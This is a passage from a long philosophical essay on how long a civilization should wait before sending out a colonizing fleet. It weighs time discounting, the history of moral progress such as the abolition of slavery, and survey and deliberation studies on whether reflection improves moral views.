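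The second question is whether the discount also applies to the past. If it does, then at a rate of 1%, a death 700 years ago was about 1,100 times as bad as a similar death today. If it applies only to the future, people can make choices that they know someone will later regret. A civilization with a δ of 1% would launch today rather than wait a thousand years for much better values. Its descendants at the end of the age of galaxies would give all of the past equal weight and wish it had waited. Greaves considers such regret less serious than adopting a plan that one knows one will later try to reverse.

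Discounting at rate δ affects people who are already alive as well as those who don't exist yet. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that a 3% rate values the lifetime welfare of people over 50 twice as highly as their children's, and four times as highly as their grandchildren's.

Many people are impatient about their own lives, but this is weak support for discounting other people's lives. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) accepts that if satisfying preferences is what matters, a person's wish to have something sooner counts, even if it is irrational. But when the costs and benefits fall on different generations, no single person has a preference about when to receive them.

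### Arguments for a positive rate

One argument for discounting is mathematical. If the future never ends, its undiscounted value can add up to infinity, so we can't use the total to rank one good future above another. The economist Tjalling Koopmans and others showed that treating all times equally conflicts with other plausible conditions on ranking endless futures. One reply is that humanity's future will probably be finite. Ord also notes that discounting doesn't solve the problem if value can grow exponentially.

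Even if the mathematical argument succeeds, it gives no reason for the fleet to hurry. Partha Dasgupta points out that any positive rate, however small, is enough, and Greaves gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year as an example. At that rate, discounting over a ten-thousand-year wait would reduce the value of expansion by one part in 10⁹⁸.

Another argument is that a zero rate demands too much of people now. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on some plausible assumptions, it would require them to save more than two-thirds of their income for later generations, who would probably be richer anyway. Some economists blame Arrow's other assumptions instead, such as how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The argument has little force against waiting, because a safe and prosperous civilization can postpone its launch without requiring its members to live in poverty.

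The most promising argument for pure time preference appeals to partiality. Most people think it is permissible to care more about their own children than about strangers, so perhaps each generation may care more about those close to it in time. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, calls this "discounting for kinship". In a talk, Mogensen quotes Stern describing it as the only ethical argument for a positive rate "that has some traction". Cowen and Parfit reply that we can allow this partiality without claiming that later happiness is worth less. A parent may help their own child first while believing that a stranger's pain is just as bad.

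Mogensen defends the idea against Parfit's objections but finds other limitations. He argues that these limitations mostly disappear when the global community decides as a whole, as it might about climate change. The waiting civilization also decides as one body, so it could perhaps use this defence.

But partiality between generations doesn't support a constant discount rate over millions of years. The fleet can settle Andromeda in 2.5 million years or ten thousand years after that. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the earlier settlers count about 10⁴³ times as much as the later ones. Both groups are extremely distant descendants, so it is hard to see how kinship could justify weighting them so differently.

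A partial view that levels off seems more plausible. Suppose the weight of a life t years from now is

f + (1 − f) × exp(−δt),

where f is the weight of the most distant strangers. If δ is 1% and f is one in a thousand, the second term has practically vanished long before anyone reaches Andromeda. Settlers who arrive in 2.5 million years and those who arrive ten thousand years later then have the same weight, and the wait again loses only about two-millionths of the reachable galaxies. People could give far more weight to their grandchildren than to distant settlers and still have almost no reason to send the fleet early.

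Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, respond to the argument that delay wastes an enormous number of lives. They think wellbeing should receive less moral concern the further in the future it lies, partly because of special duties and because it is uncertain who will ever exist. If they are right, there is less reason to worry both about losing galaxies and about filling them with the wrong things.

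### What experts recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed economists and others who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. They asked about public projects with effects more than a century away. They wrote to 627 people and analysed 197 responses, of which 180 gave a figure for the rate of pure time preference, δ.

The most common answer was zero, and 38% of respondents chose a rate between 0 and 0.1%. The median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the highest answer was 8%. Drupp and colleagues conclude that there is no broad consensus for a rate at or near zero, contrary to a 2014 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

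At the median rate, a century's wait would have to raise q by 65%, and in the worked example the fleet should leave immediately. Even the 38% of respondents with the lowest rates would disagree about how long to wait, since the best wait is 13,600 years at a rate of zero and 470 years at 0.1%. But the respondents were advising on projects such as flood defences and cutting emissions, and may not have wanted to apply the same rate for millions of years. The survey also had no separate question about extinction risk, so some respondents may have included it in δ.

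Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked philosophers similar questions. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, 29 philosophers with expertise in discounting took part. As a group, they strongly supported a total discount rate of 2%, which most economists also accepted.

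This agreement is weak evidence about pure time preference, because the 2% also covers growth. If consumption grows by 1.6% a year, the economists' median forecast, a δ of zero with an η of 1.25 gives exactly 2%, and so does a δ of 0.4% with an η of 1. In the worked example, a δ of zero allows a wait of thousands of years, while a δ of 0.4% allows none.

### How other people weigh future lives

Surveys of the public give conflicting results. In one, *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked 3,000 households to compare saving lives now with saving them later. For the median respondent, saving one person today was as good as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in a century. These answers imply yearly discount rates of about 7% over 25 years and 4% over a century. If the rate keeps falling as the horizon lengthens, applying either figure to a ten-thousand-year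 wait would exaggerate how much people discount.

Respondents may also have had reasons other than pure time preference, such as expecting better medicine to save future people anyway or doubting that a programme would still be working in a hundred years. The psychologist Shane Frederick put different versions of such questions to 401 respondents in 2003. The rate implied by their answers changed greatly with the wording, and in many versions they showed no preference for present generations over later ones. Ord cites this work as evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others.

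More recently, *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reported six studies in which 5,095 Americans chose between saving lives now and a less certain chance of saving more lives in later generations. People gave less weight to lives that were further away in time or less certain to be saved. Waiting to expand into space also means giving up a definite opportunity for an uncertain one, so a civilization's members may dislike waiting even if their δ is zero.

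Some people's concern for the future may stop at a certain point. The Conversation (2026) reports a survey that asked Americans which of the next 50 generations deserved moral concern. On average they included about 28 generations, or roughly 700 years. The survey covered only 1,250 years, so it couldn't show whether anyone's concern had no limit. Someone whose concern ended after 700 years would have no reason to care whether we lost distant galaxies or what the probes built there.

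## The historical record: has moral change been progress, and how fast?

How long to wait depends on how quickly the value share q would rise. The worked example of the stopping rule assumed, without evidence, that reflection closes 0.1% of the remaining gap each year. No civilization has paused for ten thousand years to examine its values, so the closest evidence is how moral views and practices have changed over the past few centuries, mostly among people who were not focused on moral reflection.

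### How long the large changes took

Medieval courts could execute people for gossip or for stealing cabbages, and investigators tortured suspected witches until they named others. The philosopher Michael Huemer collects such examples in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) to show how far attitudes have moved. The table combines his figures with dates for the end of slavery from Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) and The New York Review of Books.

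| Change | Period | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| An organised campaign ends Britain's slave trade | 1787–1807 | 20 years |
| Britain abolishes slavery itself | 1787–1833 | 46 years |
| Slavery becomes illegal throughout the Americas | 1780s–1888 | about 100 years |
| Women gain the vote in nearly every country | mostly since about 1920 | about 100 years |
| Democracy spreads from no country to about half of them | since 1800 | about 200 years |
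| Europe and most of the world abolish judicial torture | since about 1600 | about 400 years |
| Europe's yearly murder rate falls from 35 to 3 per 100,000 people | since 1300 | about 700 years |

These times make moral change look faster than it was, because most start when the change was already under way. Slavery is as old as recorded history. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Evan Williams, 2015) notes that the Romans thought themselves civilized for having abolished human sacrifice, while still crucifying people and keeping slaves. In the mid-1500s, the Spanish court debated whether the Crown could enslave Native Americans, but more than two centuries passed before a movement set out to end the slave trade. Opinion then changed quickly. According to The Nation's *The New World Order*, the historian David Brion Davis observed that slavery was entirely respectable before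 the middle of the eighteenth century and widely condemned by the 1780s.

A civilization that began a thousand-year wait for better values in Roman times would still have had slaves at the end of it, while one that began in 1750 could have seen slavery outlawed across the Americas in 138 years. Moral progress that comes in jumps is hard to plan around, because a long period without improvement doesn't show that none is coming.

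### Whether convergence is evidence of moral truth

Huemer thinks values have become more liberal because people have been discovering objective moral facts. He uses "liberal" to mean treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. Attitudes to war, slavery, torture, women's rights and empire have all moved in this direction over centuries, in nearly every society. Random drift would be unlikely to produce such a pattern. Huemer compares this convergence with that in science. Ancient Egyptians and the Iroquois had very different accounts of how the Earth formed, but astronomers in Egypt and Japan now agree.

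In his account, moral progress can happen without anyone seeing the whole moral truth. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice an error. They propose a modest reform, because it is hard to think far outside one's own culture. They also tend to argue well and have influential jobs, so society changes a little, and the next reformers start from there. John Locke, for example, defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists. Once people had accepted his version, others could extend toleration further.

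If Huemer is right, history strongly supports waiting, since values should keep improving as long as reformers are free to speak. But his argument treats each issue and each country as independent evidence, and they aren't independent. The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that the women's rights movement came directly out of the campaign against slavery. In another interview, *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. If so, the agreement among countries that slavery is wrong is weaker evidence of moral progress than if each had reached that view on its own.

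Forethought's essay on moral convergence objects more generally that modern people got their values from the same history they are judging, so they will naturally think it went in the right direction. If Germany had won the Second World War, people might now look back with approval on a long shift towards authoritarian values.

This objection is weaker where the evidence doesn't depend on modern opinion. Enslaved people ran away and rebelled in every period, whatever the philosophers of their time thought. Brown takes the elaborate defences of slavery in Greece and Rome as a sign that people felt it needed defending. Someone can conclude from this that abolition was an improvement without first assuming that people today are wise. That kind of conclusion is harder to reach when those affected can't object.

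Whether the overall change was progress also depends on the moral view. Forethought points out that if American women had kept having at least four children on average, the United States would now have more than a billion people. On the total view, the move to smaller families may have been an enormous loss. The total view gives the strongest reason to regret losing galaxies, and it also makes the past two centuries look much less like steady improvement.

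### What people may be getting wrong now

Williams argues that modern societies are probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it. Nearly every earlier society did, though many of its members sincerely believed they were good people. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first without serious blind spots.

His second argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose someone is 95% confident that each of 15 practices, such as current levels of imprisonment or aid to the poor, is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

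0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%.

If no two of the practices could both be catastrophic, the chance falls to 25%. But it could be higher than 46% if a society that is right about one practice is likely to be right about the rest. Williams thinks a full list would be much longer than 15 and that some entries would deserve less than 95% confidence.

Both arguments give the fleet's designers reason to distrust their plan, but the same arguments would apply to whatever plan the civilization has in ten thousand years. Williams expects that the first generation to make no serious moral mistakes will probably have grown up with parents who made very few. This suggests a rough test for when to stop waiting. If people are still appalled by what their grandparents did, their civilization's values probably still need to improve. Passing the test would prove little, though, because people who had stopped thinking about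 morality would not be appalled by their grandparents either.

Factory farming is the clearest example of how human conduct may have become much worse. It did not exist in 1900. By 2025, according to Forethought, factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year, or more than eight for every person alive. Even if each animal has only a small moral weight, the total is very large. Williams supposes that a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human and that the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness. Killing 100 million pigs a year, as the United States does, would then be as wrong as killing a million people a year.

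People ate meat in 1900, but they had no cheap way to confine billions of birds. Technology multiplied the effects of an attitude people already had, so the growth of factory farming doesn't show that they became more callous. The probes would likewise multiply the effects of the civilization's attitude to burrowers.

Chickens also can't campaign for themselves. Enslaved people, women and workers helped to win their own rights through protest, strikes and revolt, and abolition might have taken far longer without such resistance. Burrowers confined underground may be no more able than chickens to organise. The civilization would therefore probably take longer to reconsider its treatment of them than the speed of abolition suggests.

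### Why concern for outsiders grows and shrinks

Some moral changes have been reversed. Germany in the 1920s was a centre of science and art, and within twenty years its government had murdered about six million Jews.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell offer an explanation for both moral progress and its reversals, based on an analogy with water fleas. Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators while they are developing. The armour protects them from predators but is otherwise a burden. Buchanan and Powell suggest that human hostility to outsiders similarly develops among people who grow up with signs of threat, such as infectious disease, scarce resources or hostile neighbours. Where those signs are absent, people can come to care about a much wider group.

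Buchanan and Powell draw some of their evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. The stranger has stated in advance which offers to accept, and if the offer falls short, neither player gets anything. People from societies with developed markets are much more likely to treat the stranger fairly, while those from societies without such markets often have little hesitation about very unequal divisions. Buchanan and Powell infer that regular, peaceful trade teaches people to see strangers as partners.

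They therefore call inclusive morality a "luxury good", which becomes widespread and stable only where life is fairly safe. People can lose it if harsh conditions return, or if they come to believe that harsh conditions have returned. Leaders who benefit from that belief can spread it even when it is false.

The waiting civilization has ended war and disease, so on this account its conditions are unusually good for moral progress. But Buchanan and Powell stress that safety makes wider concern possible without guaranteeing it. They trace the honour culture of the American South to livestock herders who needed a reputation for violence to deter thieves, and that culture has been slow to change even though the need passed long ago. Their account may also give little reason to expect concern for the burrowers, who neither threaten the civilization nor can trade with it, because fairness that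 people learn through trade need not extend to creatures outside it.

Buchanan and Powell conclude that the recent trend towards inclusion "is not inevitable or perhaps even probable". They also warn that people soon take moral progress for granted and may not notice when its foundations weaken. This is a particular danger during a long wait, because after five thousand years of peace, few people may remember why their ancestors set up the institutions that protect it.

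### Was the abolition of slavery likely?

Jacobin's *Slavery, Capitalism, and the Politics of Abolition* (2024) notes that popular accounts describe abolition as anything from inevitable progress to a historical aberration. Historians have argued about this since 1944, when Eric Williams claimed in *Capitalism and Slavery* that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground.

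Wyman-McCarthy reports that research in the 1970s disproved the claim that slavery ended because it had stopped being profitable, by showing that the Atlantic slave economy remained profitable well into the nineteenth century. The historian Seymour Drescher called Britain's abolition of its slave trade "econocide" because it harmed the country's economic interests. Brown knows of no case in the Americas in which slaveholders gave up slavery because it no longer paid. The idea that free markets undermined slavery has lasted longer, but according to Wyman-McCarthy, almost all scholarship today at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

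Brown's explanation begins with the American Revolution. Many people in Britain and its colonies already felt uneasy about slavery, but hardly anyone acted on it. During the conflict, American patriots blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American planters, which turned a private discomfort into a political issue. Activists in London took it up in the late 1780s. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution set them back, but Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807. After 1815, Britain was the most powerful country in the world and used diplomatic and military pressure to stop other countries' slave trades. Brown thinks that without these events, slavery could have lasted into the twentieth century.

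Brown's view of the odds isn't entirely settled. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", given where the world had been in the eighteenth. In the other interview, he denies that abolition was inevitable but says he isn't claiming it was unlikely. He also warns that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise.

The timing of abolition is the best reason to doubt that it was a lucky accident. The campaign arose in the same country and decades as the Industrial Revolution, after thousands of years without anything like it. Brown accepts that historians have more to learn about the connection. He rejects the general claim that wealth and education turn people against slavery, because the richest European countries of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to it. But he allows that a growing middle class, rich enough to take part in politics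 but not to own slaves, may have mattered.

What this implies for a civilization that simply waits depends on why abolition happened:

- If people were gradually recognising a moral truth, as Huemer believes, waiting should eventually help the burrowers too.
- If industrial economies had outgrown slavery, waiting may do little, because this civilization industrialised long ago and still breeds burrowers. Cheaper mining machines might end the practice at home without changing anyone's opinion of it, and settlers could then breed burrowers for some other purpose.
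- If abolition needed an unusual combination of people and events, time alone won't free anyone, though a longer wait gives such a combination more chances to occur.

I find the third reading the most convincing for the date and speed of abolition.

It is weaker evidence about whether slavery would have survived for another thousand years, because a campaign against slavery could have started at many other times in so long a period.

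### What would still drive change during a pause

A deliberate pause would remove several of the forces that ended slavery. War turned slavery into a political issue in the British Empire, and Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation to help win the Civil War. Outside pressure has changed beliefs as well as behaviour. Forethought cites the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the federal government. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. A peaceful civilization that decides as one body has no foreign power to pressure it, and it is already rich, so more wealth may not change its values much further.

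Argument would remain, and abolition gives some evidence that it can win against economic interest. The Quakers, who did much of the early organising, had owned slaves since they first arrived in the Americas. But they had no fixed theology and tolerated dissent more than other churches did, so members who thought slaveholding was un-Quaker could gradually persuade the rest. One of them, Benjamin Lay, had seen slavery in Barbados and used street theatre to shame slave owners, decades before a national campaign began. A civilization that wants its values to improve while it waits therefore needs to tolerate dissenters, even those whom almost everyone finds exasperating.

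But believing that slavery was wrong was rarely enough to make people act against it. Brown thinks that nearly every abolitionist had some other purpose that mattered at least as much to them, such as religious reform or making a name for themselves. He compares slavery with eating meat, which he thinks people know to be cruel and do anyway. If he is right, the civilization could become convinced that burrowers matter after ten thousand years of moral inquiry and still keep them in the mines.

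Moral progress could also be faster during a pause than it has been in the past, because no past society made finding its own moral mistakes a main aim. Williams thinks this search would justify sacrifices on the scale of a war, including more spending on science and education. He also wants laws that later generations can easily change. In 1861, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. The states never ratified it. A civilization that wrote its present view of burrowers into the rules of the pause would make the same mistake.

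### From a few centuries to ten thousand years

The table shows what the stopping rule recommends if the past 250 years closed some fraction of the gap between the values people had and the best they could have reached, and if a civilization starting with a q of 0.1 and approaching 0.5 would continue at the same pace. The calculation uses a loss from delay of one part in a billion a year and no discounting.

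| Share of the gap closed in 250 years | Yearly pace | Best wait if there is no danger | Yearly danger at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28% | 5,300 years | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0.042% | 30,000 years | 0.17% |
| 1% | 0.004% | 260,000 years | 0.016% |

For a safe civilization, even the slowest pace of moral progress justifies a long wait. A civilization in danger would need a much more accurate estimate of the pace than history can provide. Opinion surveys measure beliefs more directly, but the World Values Survey, a large international series, began only in 1981.

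The table also assumes that progress lasts. Suppose instead that each year there is a chance a that the civilization corrects a particular error and a chance b that it falls back into it. After a long enough wait, the probability that it holds the correct view is about

a / (a + b).

If a is one in 2,000 and b is one in 10,000, this is 83%. If b is one in 100, it is below 5%, however long the wait. The history of slavery is consistent with both cases. No country in the Americas has made slavery legal again since Brazil abolished it in 1888, but even with a 1% chance of relapse each year, there would be a one-in-four chance of going 138 years without a relapse.

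The civilization could do better by launching soon after a moral correction, before it had time to relapse. To do that, its members would have to tell a correction from a relapse, which would be difficult because people who have just changed their minds usually think their views have improved.

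## Surveys and experiments: does reflection change moral views for the better?

Researchers can use surveys and experiments to observe people changing their minds, which historical records seldom allow. They have measured whether people who discuss a question come to agree, become more consistent, learn facts or behave differently. A civilization might hope that ten thousand years of reflection would bring all of these changes, but it could go through them all and still be wrong about the burrowers.

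### Four decades of national values

In the World Values Survey, people around the world have answered many of the same questions since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. For each of 40 questions, they scaled the answers from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how much the averages varied.

The countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia, and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Most of the widening happened in the earlier decades. Countries in the same region became more alike over the same period, so the divergence was between regions.

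Countries' moral views can move apart even if they are approaching the same final view. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. If two countries start with the same view and approach the same final view, but one closes 3% of the remaining distance each year and the other 1%, the gap between them grows for about 55 years before it starts to shrink. The survey has been running for little more than 40 years.

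This can't explain every case. The proportion of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while the proportion of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. On the seven questions on which views diverged most, Jackson and Medvedev found that average views became more permissive in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. That fits poorly with Huemer's claim that nearly every society is moving in a liberal direction, though Huemer is writing about change over centuries.

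The survey measures agreement on stated values, but more agreement isn't always an improvement. If most countries shared a prejudice in 1981 and some have since given it up, countries now agree less on that issue even though some of their views have improved.

### Philosophers eleven years apart

Professional philosophers are closer than World Values Survey respondents to the kind of inquirers a civilization might have in mind when it plans to spend millennia thinking. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) compared surveys they ran in 2009 and 2020, looking both at a similar set of about 100 departments and at the individuals who answered both times.

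One question was about the main theories of how to act. *Consequentialism* judges actions by their outcomes. *Deontology* holds that some duties bind us even when breaking them would do more good. *Virtue ethics* starts from what a person of good character would do.

| Theory accepted or favoured | Similar departments, 2009 | Similar departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
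| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Several, none or another answer | 32.3% | 38.0% | 31.8% | 36.8% |

No theory gained support across the departments. The figure in the last row rose, perhaps partly because the 2020 form made it easier to choose more than one theory. In the full 2020 sample of 1,785 philosophers, 37% favoured virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, with some people counted more than once. Only 23% of those invited completed the survey, and most of them work in the English-speaking analytic tradition, so other philosophers may be divided differently.

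Individuals rarely changed their minds. Across the 30 questions that appeared in both surveys, most views gained or lost less than two percentage points of relative support among the people who answered twice. Bourget and Chalmers think younger philosophers who joined after 2009 account for much of the difference between how departments and individuals changed. This resembles the idea MacAskill associates with Max Planck, that new views win when older generations die. If new views do win this way, a civilization whose members live for thousands of years may need some other way for its views to change.

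Philosophers agree much more about some practices than about theories. In 2020, 82% thought first-trimester abortion permissible and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible, but they were split on eating meat, which 48% accepted and 45% rejected. They also disagreed about which beings are conscious. About 65% thought that some fish are, 35% said the same of flies, and 39% expected some future AI systems to be. The burrowers probably belong with these harder cases, since people who agree that suffering is bad can still disagree about what suffers.

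### Why argument seldom settles the big questions

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, measures progress by how far a field converges on the truth about its big questions. By his count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 open problems David Hilbert listed in 1900 and partly solved seven more. Philosophers have reached universal agreement on none of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

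Chalmers blames philosophy's method of argument. Mathematicians start from axioms that nearly everyone accepts, and scientists from observations, but a philosophical argument for a strong conclusion almost always includes a premise that an opponent can reject without much embarrassment. For example, a critic might argue that burrowers matter because they can suffer and whatever can suffer matters. A designer who dislikes this conclusion can deny that suffering alone is enough, and perhaps add that only beings with long-term plans count. The critic then has to attack this new claim, and both sides develop their positions further but still disagree.

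It is harder to say why philosophical questions are like this. Perhaps questions leave philosophy once someone finds a way to answer them, as those of physics did. Some opponents may be using the same word for different things, and in some areas there may be no objective truth to converge on. Chalmers considers seven such explanations and thinks all may be partly right, but incomplete even together. More of the same work doesn't seem to help. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that professional philosophers have produced more and more work over the long term without converging on the big questions.

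If the questions are too hard for human minds, ten thousand years of ordinary thinking won't answer them. Chalmers leaves open whether they are, and suggests that if so, people might have to enhance their own intelligence or build more capable minds.

However, philosophers do converge on smaller claims, especially negative ones that rule out a particular theory. Such agreement might be enough to correct much of the fleet's plan. To reconsider the burrowers, the civilization only has to reject the claim that nothing that happens to them matters, which it can do without first choosing between deontology and consequentialism.

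### A weekend in Dallas

Ordinary citizens can change their views substantially in a few days. In September 2019, researchers brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll described in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). Participants received briefing papers that experts with opposing views had checked for balance. They talked in groups of about 13 with neutral moderators, questioned panels of competing experts, and gave their final opinions confidentially. A comparison group of 844 people answered the same questionnaires without attending.

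Before the event, Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of the policy proposals. By the end, they had moved closer on 22 of them, while the comparison group had hardly changed. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%. Members of each party also felt much more warmly towards the other party.

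People who began at the end of the scale could only move inward, so some of them would probably have looked more moderate the second time anyway. The comparison group helps to rule this out as the whole explanation. Among those who started at the extremes, the parties moved closer on all 26 proposals, and by significantly more than similar people who had stayed at home.

The event measured agreement and, through factual questions, some of what participants knew. It is less clear that anyone's moral views changed. Democrats who turned against expensive proposals were worried about the national debt, and some came to doubt that one minimum wage would suit every part of the country. People can change their minds in this way without changing what they care about.

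Only registered voters were eligible, so no undocumented immigrants took part, but opinion still moved in their favour. This is encouraging for the burrowers, who would also be missing from any debate about their future. However, many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and could describe their lives to the group, while nobody in the waiting civilization has such ties to the burrowers.

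Fishkin and colleagues say that some of the effects on opinion faded, and according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants "ultimately went back to their old views". Other effects persisted. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, surveyed both groups again about a year later and found differences in how they intended to vote. Their actual voting also differed, which the paper attributes to greater political engagement. According to Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, these effects were most likely in people who had begun to follow politics more closely. The weekend may therefore have had a more lasting effect on people's interest in politics than on how much they agreed.

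### Agreement without an answer key

When people change their minds about a moral question, researchers can measure how much those people agree with one another, but not how often they are right. There is no outcome to check their views against, as there is when a forecaster compares a prediction with the next day's weather.

Agreement is evidence for a view only if people are more likely to agree on it when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a weekend of discussion would lead people to accept a right view 60% of the time and a wrong view 40% of the time. Someone who gave a view even odds beforehand should be 60% confident in it after the group accepts it. If the group would accept right and wrong views equally often, perhaps because people want to get along, its agreement is no evidence. Researchers could estimate these rates only if they already had a list of right answers.

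The same problem applies when a machine helps people to agree. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported experiments with 5,734 participants in Britain. Participants in small groups wrote their opinions on a political or social question, and an AI system drafted a statement meant to express what they had in common. They criticised the draft, and the system revised it. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and often moved towards a shared position afterwards. A virtual citizens' assembly, whose members were chosen to resemble the British population, gave similar results.

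The comparison with human mediators is useful, but it measures only which statement people prefer and how far they agree after a short exchange. A skilled mediator can write a statement that two opponents both accept but interpret differently. Even sincere agreement reflects only the concerns of those in the group. The successful statements reflected the views of dissenting participants, but a burrower can't criticize the draft.

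### From the classroom to the dining hall

Changing what people say about animals may do little for the animals if those people keep eating meat. In a study published in 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether teaching could change behaviour. They assigned 1,332 students in four large university philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each group read an article, had a 50-minute discussion, and could watch a related video.

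Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. The proportion of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group.

Purchases are better evidence than questionnaire answers, because students who want to please a teacher have little reason to change what they buy for lunch. But the study couldn't show which part of the lesson had worked, since some students may have been convinced by the argument and others may have reacted to the video. It also followed purchases for too short a time to show whether the students would still be eating less meat years later.

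The receipts also can't show that the students were right to buy less meat. Someone who thinks eating meat is harmless would say the class had taught the students something false. An equally skilful lesson in favour of eating meat might have led them to buy more, and a civilization could use good teaching to spread either view.

Long study of ethics doesn't seem to bring philosophers much closer to agreement about eating meat. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, about 49% of specialists in normative ethics favoured vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 45% of all respondents. Respondents gave only their opinions, so some of the 49% may still eat meat.

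### The order of the questions

If people reflect well, their answers shouldn't depend on which of two examples they hear first. The usual test uses a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one case, you can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path.

Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order of such cases affected professional philosophers about as much as it did other academics and people outside universities. In further experiments in 2015, they had some participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case before answering. Neither the pause nor expertise on the specific issue reduced the effect.

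Bourget and Chalmers found the same pattern in their 2020 survey. Among philosophers who wouldn't push the man, 84% of those who saw the switch case first would switch the trolley, compared with 67% of those who saw the footbridge case first. Perhaps the footbridge case reminds people that they object to killing one person to save others, and they then apply the objection more widely. They also tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no clear order effects, so the trolley effect may be unusually large.

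These experiments measure consistency, which is closer to correctness than agreement is, although consistent answers could still all be wrong. If the order of two questions changes someone's answer, the person would have been wrong in at least one order (or, for an antirealist, was not reporting a settled preference).

The pause lasted seconds or minutes, so its failure doesn't show that years of thought would fail too. The more worrying possibility for a long wait is that early examples shape how people see later ones. A civilization that first discussed the burrowers as mining equipment might view them differently from one that first discussed them as animals, even if both eventually heard every argument.

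### Why days can do what decades don't

The voters in Dallas moved closer together in four days, but countries' values drifted apart over four decades and philosophers remained divided over eleven years. Discussion within a single country doesn't always bring people closer together either. *Endogenous Partitions* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2023) grouped Americans by their values and found that polarization between the groups was stable over roughly the same period as the World Values Survey.

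The setting is probably part of the explanation. In everyday life, people mostly talk politics with people who already agree with them. In Dallas they met opponents, received balanced briefings and didn't have to declare a final position in front of the group. Reading alone doesn't seem to be enough. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier Deliberative Polls that separated the information from the discussion, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

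But philosophers also meet opponents and read arguments on both sides, and they don't converge. This may be because they met the best objections long ago and worked out replies, whereas many of the voters had probably never heard the other party's case from someone they liked. A first serious conversation could then change views much more than the hundredth, which would have very little effect. The Dallas results fit this explanation, since Republicans and Democrats moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had not sharply divided the parties. If this is right, a long reflection could make rapid progress at first and then stall for thousands of years, unless people kept finding new arguments.

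Timing exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers in Dallas measured opinions just before people went home, when any effect would have been strongest. A survey taken after decades of discussion records only effects that have lasted. The questions also differ, since a voter can give up a tax proposal more easily than a philosopher can give up a theory of ethics. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people the same moral questions over decades, with some deliberating regularly and others not.

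### What a decade can say about ten thousand years

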